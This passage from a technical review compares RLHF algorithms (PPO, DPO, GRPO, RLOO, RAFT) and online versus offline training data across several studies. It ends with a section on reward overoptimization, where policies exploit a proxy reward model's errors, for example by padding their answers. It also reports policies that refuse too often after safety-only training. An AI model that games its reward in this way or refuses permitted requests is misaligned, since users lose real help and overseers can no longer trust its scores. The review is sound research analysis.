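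These tests also allow a direct comparison of PPO with best-of-n, because both methods used the same SFT model and reward models. The "mixed" reward models were trained on several datasets.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 46.0 | – | 5.0 | – |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
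| 13B, mixed | 60.5 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixed | 67.5 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 31.6 |

Best-of-16 did better on arithmetic with every reward model, and PPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. This difference may come from how far each method moves from the reference model. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8, while PPO can move much further. In PPO runs with a smaller $\beta$, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose and GSM8K scores fell. GPT-4 also both judges AlpacaEval 2 and supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so optimizing the reward model further helps especially on that benchmark.

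PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on average but took much longer to train. A PPO run on UltraFeedback took about three days, plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Unlike DPO, PPO can train on prompts without labels. Ivison and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62% by running PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set with a 70B reward model.

### How much PPO's settings matter

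Xu and colleagues report larger leads for PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers to 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45 to 29. A reward model not used in training scored PPO at 0.718, DPO at 0.611 and the SFT model at 0.532.

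In this experiment, the choice of data mattered as much as the choice between PPO and DPO. Training only on a helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.602, a drop slightly larger than the gap between PPO and DPO on the full dataset.

The best method on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, depended on which pairs remained in the training set. Xu and colleagues labeled the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In the next table, the first number is the share of safe answers and the second is a helpfulness score from a separate model, where zero is the level of a released baseline model.

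| Training setup | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 55.4%, −4.19 | 99.5%, +1.69 |
| All pairs, after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8%, −1.62 | 99.6%, +4.47 |
| Without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8%, +2.46 | 92.6%, +5.88 |
| Also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8%, −2.86 | 94.9%, −8.04 |

PPO did far better than DPO on the full dataset but worse after both kinds of filtering. With only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response left, the reward model could learn only about safety, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. The last two rows are less well matched than the first two, because DPO had the extra SFT and PPO apparently did not. Xu and colleagues' main safety comparison is also less well matched, because it compares PPO trained on all pairs with DPO trained on the doubly filtered pairs.

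PPO also led by a wide margin on programming problems, where test cases check the answers. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each fine-tuned version of Code Llama 34B generated 1,000 programs per problem, and ten that passed the public tests were submitted. The PPO version solved 22.4% of problems, compared with 15.2% after SFT alone, 3.2% after an iterative form of DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which left the model writing meaningless code.

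The training runs differed in more than the algorithm. Xu and colleagues trained the PPO model for 16 epochs (passes over the prompts) on programs it generated, with rewards from the test cases, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They trained the ordinary DPO model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and stopped after one epoch because its performance had already deteriorated. They fixed DPO's learning rate and tuned only its batch size, though they also checked other values of $\beta$ on two tasks and found little difference.

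PPO received more attention, and with three changes it succeeded on code, where it had previously failed. The table shows the scores as each change is added. APPS is another set of programming problems, scored by the percentage solved by at least one of five programs. The CodeContests scores here allow 1,000 attempts.

| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
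|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With a large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With a moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in a batch to a common mean and spread, so a few extreme values can't dominate an update. A larger batch averages each update over more responses. The moving-average reference slowly follows the policy during training, which weakens the pull toward the original SFT model and so changes the regularizer as well as the implementation.

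Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems, 16 points more than basic PPO but 10 points less than the final version of PPO. A comparison with only basic PPO would therefore have favored DPO. The three changes made to basic PPO hardly mattered on dialogue.

Advice about batch size can also appear to conflict when experiments enlarge the batch in different ways. Ivison and colleagues found that sampling 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 lowered PPO's average score by 0.6 points. They kept 64 responses per update, so the policy had already changed several times before it learned from the last responses in each batch. Xu and colleagues used a larger batch that also put more responses into each update.

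### Simpler forms of reinforcement learning

PPO may also do badly because it is more complicated than the task requires. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that its added components suit problems where training starts from a random policy and updates are very noisy. After SFT, a language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, and it receives the reward only once the response is complete.

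They tested this by removing parts of PPO. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went slightly better without it. They also varied $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much PPO relies on the observed reward rather than its value model's predictions. The highest reward came at $\lambda = 1$, where the value model serves only as a baseline.

The main comparison used Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, with the same reward model for all methods except DPO, which needs none. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is a form of rejection sampling that draws new responses throughout training and trains the model to imitate the best one for each prompt. The next table gives each model's win rate in percent against the answers in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

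| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. The largest gap probably reflects a failed PPO run. PPO's Llama answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. PPO also earned less reward than REINFORCE from the same reward model, even though both algorithms were used to maximize that reward. These results are good evidence that simple methods can work and that PPO is easy to get wrong, but they don't show how well PPO can do.

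A much larger benchmark from November 2025 also ranks PPO below simpler methods. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B more than 3,500 times. They tuned each algorithm over a grid of the same size, with three values for each of three settings. A 7B model then compared the best run of each algorithm with the SFT model on 200 prompts per task. The table gives some of the win rates in percent.

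| Method | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n, cloned into the model | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| RSO | 61 | 66 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and cloned best-of-n as the top performers, but IPO was no better than the SFT model on HH-RLHF. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the first five methods on TL;DR are statistically indistinguishable. However, GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO is too large to be sampling error.

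The judge adds uncertainty because it was only about 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, a model better than the SFT model on every prompt would still win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75%, slightly more than that maximum. Chance could explain the difference, but the judge may also have been biased toward something about GRPO's style.

Some runs collapsed and gave the same output repeatedly while still earning high rewards, so Spangher and colleagues advise reading reward curves together with win rates. They also warn that collapse may have inflated some of their rewards.

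The algorithms had equal budgets but may not have been tuned equally well. PPO's grid covered the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, but none of the three changes that improved PPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Many algorithms also did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so a lower one might have improved them.

The DPO in this benchmark was also unusual. It was online, and its best summarization run set DPO's own regularization weight to zero, which would prevent the model from learning anything under the standard loss. This implementation must therefore have controlled the distance from the SFT model in another way, perhaps through the KL weight that every method in the benchmark had.

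### What rejection sampling loses

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO and RAFT using the same reward model and the same number of responses sampled from the current policy. RLOO, which also learns from the bad responses, did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. With two samples per prompt, RLOO reached a reward about equal to or higher than RAFT's with four.

Keeping only the winner also makes RAFT more sensitive to errors in the reward model. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1 point, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The worse response then gets the higher score 41% of the time, and RAFT trains the model to imitate it. RLOO's coefficients depend on the difference between the two scores, so noise makes individual coefficients less reliable, but their average still favors the better response as much as it would without noise. When Ahmadian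 and colleagues added noise of this size to the reward model's scores, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO did.

With a stronger KL penalty ($\beta$ at 0.25 or above), RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference model. This is probably because the penalty affects only which response RAFT selects. RAFT then makes that response more likely even if it is already far too likely compared with the reference model, while RLOO can make it less likely.

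Rejection sampling comes closer to matching the performance of reinforcement learning when a program can check the answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method. Because the reward measured correctness, the results may not carry over to human preferences. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, in percent.

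| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, so it differs from GRPO mainly in ignoring wrong answers. It scored only 0.2 points lower than GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 lower on Llama. Adding the ratio and clipping raised RAFT's scores by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama, so these changes mattered more than training on wrong answers did.

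The wrong answers had more effect on the course of training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ policy had concentrated its probability on fewer continuations, so it tried fewer new ways of solving problems. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 allowed larger increases in token probabilities, which kept the policy more varied and improved its later results.

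Training on wrong answers can also do harm. If all four responses to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE without a baseline pushes all four down without indicating what would be better. On Llama, removing such prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. GRPO ignores these prompts automatically because every response scores the group's average. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering explains most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, but their own tests leave some doubt. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives these responses a coefficient of zero, yet REINFORCE earned no more reward with this change than without it, and moved further from the starting model.

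### Why the rankings conflict

The next table lists the main differences in percentage points. Positive numbers favor the method named first. A point on a benchmark average is not equivalent to a point of win rate.

| Comparison | Study and task | Difference | Same source of responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO over DPO | Ivison and colleagues, average of five datasets | +0.7 | No |
| PPO over DPO | Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF, wins minus losses | +12 | No |
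| PPO over DPO | Ahmadian and colleagues, TL;DR | +1.0 | No |
| PPO over DPO | Ahmadian and colleagues, HH-RLHF, Pythia and Llama | −9.8, −29.9 | No |
| PPO over online DPO | Spangher and colleagues, TL;DR and HH-RLHF | −11, −10 | Yes |
| PPO over iterative DPO | Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | +19.2 | No |
| PPO over iterative DPO | Xiong and colleagues, Qwen | +3.7 | Nearly |
| REINFORCE with a baseline over PPO | Ahmadian and colleagues, three settings | +3.1 to +23.3 | Yes |
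| RLOO over RAFT | Ahmadian and colleagues, six comparisons | +0.8 to +9.9 | Yes |
| GRPO over RAFT++ | Xiong and colleagues, Qwen and Llama | +0.2, +0.8 | Yes |
| Final PPO over basic PPO | Xu and colleagues, introductory APPS | +26.4 | Yes |
| Best over worst of 14 datasets, all with DPO | Ivison and colleagues, benchmark average | +9.5 | No |

The studies conflict most clearly on HH-RLHF, which four of them used. PPO beat DPO in one, matched it in another and did much worse in the other two. Implementation probably explains much of this. Xu and colleagues used the improved PPO with $\lambda = 1$, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues also found best, while the PPO run that lost by 29.9 points had learned to give very short answers. On code, two versions of PPO differed by nearly as much.

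Differences in measurement also contribute to the studies' different results. Ivison and colleagues averaged scores on 11 benchmarks, many of which test abilities that training on HH-RLHF barely changes, so a method could improve replies without raising the average much. The other three studies relied mainly on model judges, whose scores depend directly on the length and style of replies.

Tuning can favor whichever method an experimenter knows best or tunes most thoroughly. Poor default settings can also make a good method perform badly, as probably happened to SimPO in Li's study. *Tricks or Traps?*, which retests popular reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning in a single framework, gives a similar warning about new algorithms. It reports that adding two techniques to PPO's plain loss, without a value model, was enough to beat GRPO and DAPO, a more elaborate relative of GRPO.

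Offline DPO differs from PPO in all three parts of the optimizer, so we cannot attribute PPO's lead in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, or its deficit in those of Ahmadian and colleagues, to the loss alone. When Spangher and colleagues trained DPO on new responses, it tied with REINFORCE with a baseline on both tasks. A test on 200 prompts could have missed a difference of several points, but the tie suggests that the source of the responses may matter more than whether the loss compares pairs or maximizes a reward.

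## Experiments that change where the training responses come from

An experimenter can isolate the effect of where the responses come from by keeping the loss fixed and training one copy of a model offline, on stored responses, and another online, on responses it generates as it learns. When Swamy and colleagues did this with DPO, online training outperformed offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points. Online training also did better in most other experiments, although some weak models learned more from stored responses than from their own.

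### One loss with stored or fresh responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sources of training responses on four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. It used the IPO loss throughout.

The offline and online versions drew on the same preference labels. Tang and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons. This golden model stood in for human judgment and relabeled every pair in the dataset. The offline policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The online version used a much smaller proxy model, trained on those same pairs, to pick the winner of each new pair of responses from the current policy. As in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, sampling therefore added no new information about preferences.

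The policies had 770 million parameters. At many points in training, Tang and colleagues used the golden model to compare the policies' responses with those of a strong fixed policy. They plotted the resulting win rates against KL divergence from the SFT model to compare the two versions at equal divergence.

At the same divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the lead, because the offline results pool runs with several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration (though earlier work had tuned it extensively on summarization).

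### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations, starting with coverage. An online policy trains on many responses that the dataset lacks. They saved all the pairs from an online run (4,000 batches of 32), shuffled them, and trained a new copy of the SFT model on them offline. This copy learned from the same responses and labels as the online policy, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. It came close to the online result only on Chatbot Arena.

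Slight shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling did. An online policy trains on responses it is currently likely to give, while the shuffled copy often trained on responses typical of a much earlier or later policy. Coverage, which Song and colleagues study in theory, is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Another possibility was that the stored responses were not good enough. Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs of better responses, both written by the final online policy, and had the golden model label the pairs instead of the proxy. The offline policy trained on these pairs still improved only slightly on the SFT model.

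Offline training did well on one further dataset, which paired responses from the SFT model with responses from an online policy after 800 steps. It did badly on another, which paired responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps, even though these also differed clearly in quality. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had trained on its responses and so wrote similar ones. Pairs worked best when at least one response resembled what the starting policy would write. A policy that almost never gives either response can lower the loss by changing the ratio of their probabilities, with little effect on its usual answers.

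The proxy model also ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies, whose log-ratios can be used for ranking. Its training accuracy was 70% to 90%, compared with about 70% at best for the offline policies. But offline policies that ranked the dataset's pairs more accurately did not generate better responses, and the online policies, which generated the best responses, ranked those pairs no better than chance.

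None of the policies could reliably rank its own samples either. If the golden model's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the theoretically optimal policy ranks every pair correctly. These runs therefore ended far from the solution the methods should agree on.

To test whether contrasting two responses caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair. The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena. However, shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training, so timing hardly mattered for imitation, though it had for IPO. This may be because a good response is worth imitating whether or not the policy would have written it.

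With larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly but did not close. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the difference in large models. The largest policy is small by current standards, so the trend is only a weak guide to how today's models would behave.

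### When a model should learn from its own responses

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when fresh responses are worth generating. They built tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In one, shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely produced the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference model already produced often.

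Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the responses were by changing how many PPO collected before each round of updates. Every update used 64 responses, so collecting 64 at a time meant that each update used the newest policy's responses, while collecting 256 meant that later updates used older ones. Fresher responses sped up learning when the best answers were short, but made little difference when the best answers were of average length. The benefit grew when the researchers shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, which made the data unlike the reference model's output. Fresher responses also gave a higher gold reward in a more realistic test on instruction following.

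Reusing the same responses did less damage than training on stale ones. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because of its clipping. Imitating the best responses worked better with two passes but worse with many, because it keeps pulling the policy back toward its earlier outputs.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses likewise helped only when the best answers were rare. Offline DPO beat imitation of the preferred responses in that case, but tied with it when the best answers were common. Online DPO, which also penalizes rejected responses but trains on fresh samples, did best when the best answers were rare, ahead of offline DPO and PPO.

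Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, found cases where models far from good answers did better training on stored responses than on their own samples. They trained several models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored UltraFeedback responses or the model's own in each round. The same preference model labeled both kinds. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate from one round, in points. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the preference model favored the model's own responses over the stored ones.

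| Model at the start of the round | Stored responses | Own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on stored responses | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on its own responses | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |

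Sun and colleagues suggest training on whichever responses the preference model favors. Following this rule leads to the better source in five of the six rows, but not for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The differences for Qwen and Phi-2 are small enough that they could be partly noise, but the difference in the Zephyr row where the rule fails is large.

As a control, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr in the first round on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. This produced a gain of 5.4 points, almost the same as training on Zephyr's own responses. After a round on stored data, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points. Their benefit was small at first and larger later, the same pattern as with Zephyr's own responses. The content of the responses therefore explains part of what looks like an effect of on-policy sampling, although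 Zephyr's own responses still did better in the second round, by 4 points.

The two studies' findings may be compatible because the studies sampled differently. A single batch from a weak model contains few good answers. Tajwar and colleagues kept sampling throughout training, so their policies could move gradually toward rare answers.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Fully online training is slow because generation has to wait for each update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues found in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) that only occasionally updating the copy of the model that generates the responses can work about as well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied the number of training steps between these updates. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the responses to ordinary user requests.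 Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of mathematics problems, and all scores are percentages.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
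| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO also used the model's own responses, generated before training began. It gained 6.3 points on Math500, compared with 11.3 for online DPO, so the other 5 points came from refreshing the responses as the policy changed. Refreshing them every 100 steps was enough on mathematics but made training unstable on user requests. There were only 1,000 training prompts, and the policy went through all of them in 32 steps.

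Switching from offline to online DPO changed scores more than switching from online DPO to GRPO on all four benchmarks. The differences were 5.0 versus 0.6 points on Math500 and 29.9 versus 7.9 on AlpacaEval 2. On user requests, GRPO trailed online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but led on ArenaHard. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an SFT term, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses, but these changes had little effect on mathematics.

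The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh responses, because some runs updated the reference model along with the model generating the responses. On mathematics, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference model weakens the regularizer, which may explain part of the online advantage. Unlike Tang and colleagues, Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence.

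### What makes a good preference pair

Developers who train offline can still choose which responses go into their pairs. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues derive what DPO learns when the preferred and rejected responses come from two separate sources. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ among the preferred responses and $\pi_l(y)$ its probability among the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins is

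$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's implied win rates match these shares, which gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The implied reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, which depends only on the dataset. If a strong model writes the preferred responses and a weak one the rejected ones, DPO rewards whatever is more typical of the strong model, including its stylistic habits. If a response makes up 6% of the preferred responses and 3% of the rejected ones, its probability relative to a response equally common in both groups rises fourfold with $\beta = 0.5$ and about a thousandfold with $\beta = 0.1$.

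Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality, then trained an 8B model on different pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the rejected response was always the worst, raising the preferred response from the second-lowest to the highest rank increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected.

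Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues tested each factor separately. Better preferred responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons where the gap was nearly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses constant added only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Sampling only the rejected responses from the current policy helped little. When Pan and colleagues did this and kept the best responses as the preferred ones, the win rate was 37.6%, compared with 36.5% for offline DPO on the best and worst responses and 35.8% for plain SFT on the best responses. Once the preferred responses were the same, the loss and the source of the rejected responses made little difference.

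This emphasis on quality seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that better responses did not improve offline training. However, those responses came from policies that had already moved far from the starting model, and the policies trained on them were less than a tenth the size of Pan and colleagues' model. A model may learn from good responses only if it is close enough to them or large enough. Quality can also mean different things. Ivison and colleagues used stronger models to write the responses, which made little difference, whereas Pan and colleagues ranked the individual responses to each prompt.

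Whether DPO makes the preferred response more likely can also depend on how much it differs from the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses when a small model had written both responses. DPO raised that probability for a larger model trained on UltraFeedback, where the two responses often come from models of very different ability. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause the most displacement, although the two experiments also trained models of different sizes.

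Removing pairs can help as much as improving them. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified difficult pairs by training DPO models on half of a dataset and measuring their loss on the other half. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. Reversing the labels of the most difficult pairs did not help, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. On a smaller dataset, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B one. However, Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff for UltraFeedback using AlpacaEval 2's own prompts, which may have inflated the gain.

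How pairs are selected seems to matter less when the policy generates them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of pairs for online DPO under the same labeling budget. The active method picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs whose implied rewards differed most. Across models of up to 7B parameters and several judges, active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

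Active selection did make some unstable runs less likely to collapse. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed. Active selection hardly changed it. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so others might do better. Random selection may work well because all the candidates come from the current policy. A stored dataset can contain many pairs that are too difficult for the model or too unlike its own answers, so a filter has more to remove.

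### Separating the algorithm from the data

In online training, the effects of the algorithm and the data can't be fully separated, because the algorithm produces the data. When Tang and colleagues trained offline on the saved online pairs in their original order, the run made the same updates as the online run, apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware. All of the online run's advantage must therefore have come through its data, but nobody could have collected those data without first running the online algorithm.

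Developers can collect prompts and human labels before choosing a training method, so these are easier to separate from the algorithm than responses are. To isolate the effect of the responses, experimenters need to test each loss with each source of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO on stored, occasionally refreshed and fresh responses but GRPO only on fresh ones, so we can't tell from their results whether GRPO depends more on freshness than DPO does. Testing this would require a version of GRPO that corrects for responses from an older policy.

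The same judge should label the responses from every source. In Swamy and colleagues' main comparison, people had labeled the stored pairs and a reward model labeled the new ones, so the labeler changed along with the source of the responses. The runs should also use the same number of distinct responses and the same rule for updating the reference model. Experimenters should compare the runs over a range of KL divergences.

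Even then, a loss can affect the result indirectly. If DPO and GRPO both train online, a small difference between their first updates changes the responses they sample next, and the two datasets become increasingly different. An experimenter could save the responses from the DPO run and train a second model on them with GRPO, in the original order, then train another model with DPO on the responses from a GRPO run. If one loss does better on both sets of responses, its advantage comes from how it uses the data, but if it does better only when each model samples for itself, the advantage comes from the data it generates. The experiment needs both directions because a model trained on another's responses is at a disadvantage, as it gradually moves away from the policy that wrote them.

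These tests may not give a single figure for how much the data contribute, because the effect of where the responses come from can depend on the loss. For example, shuffling hurt IPO far more than it hurt imitation.

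## Measurements of reward hacking against a known true reward

In theory, two methods that fully solve the same problem exploit a flawed reward to the same degree. Checking this on real training runs requires measuring what the reward gets wrong. Having people judge thousands of policies would cost too much, so most such experiments use a large reward model instead.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, established the standard design. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both scores as the policy moved away from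 the SFT model. They did not optimize against the gold score, so a widening gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, according to the proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, which was about a tornado, had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. However, the best of 30,000, an answer about potholes, had the highest gold score of all. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the trends become clear only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

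The design measures how poorly a proxy matches the gold model, so it can't detect where the gold model itself fails to match human judgments. If annotators favor long answers regardless of quality, the gold model probably does too, and a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to have improved.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the SFT model's average is zero, and used the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the measure of distance. The gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

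$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\mathrm{bon}} - b_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\mathrm{RL}} - b_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d)$$

In both curves, $a$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The researchers found both curves by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10.

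Under these formulas, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls back to the SFT model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the policy loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Suppose best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 draws. Losing all the gains would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million draws. That many draws is impractical, which protects users of best-of-n from the worst overoptimization. PPO lacks this protection because a longer run can keep moving the policy away from the SFT model.

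The proxy's quality had a large effect on both curves. With larger proxies, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, so the gold reward peaked higher and declined less. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

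### What the same KL divergence buys

PPO required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, whereas PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, and many changes to a policy, such as a change in phrasing, increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

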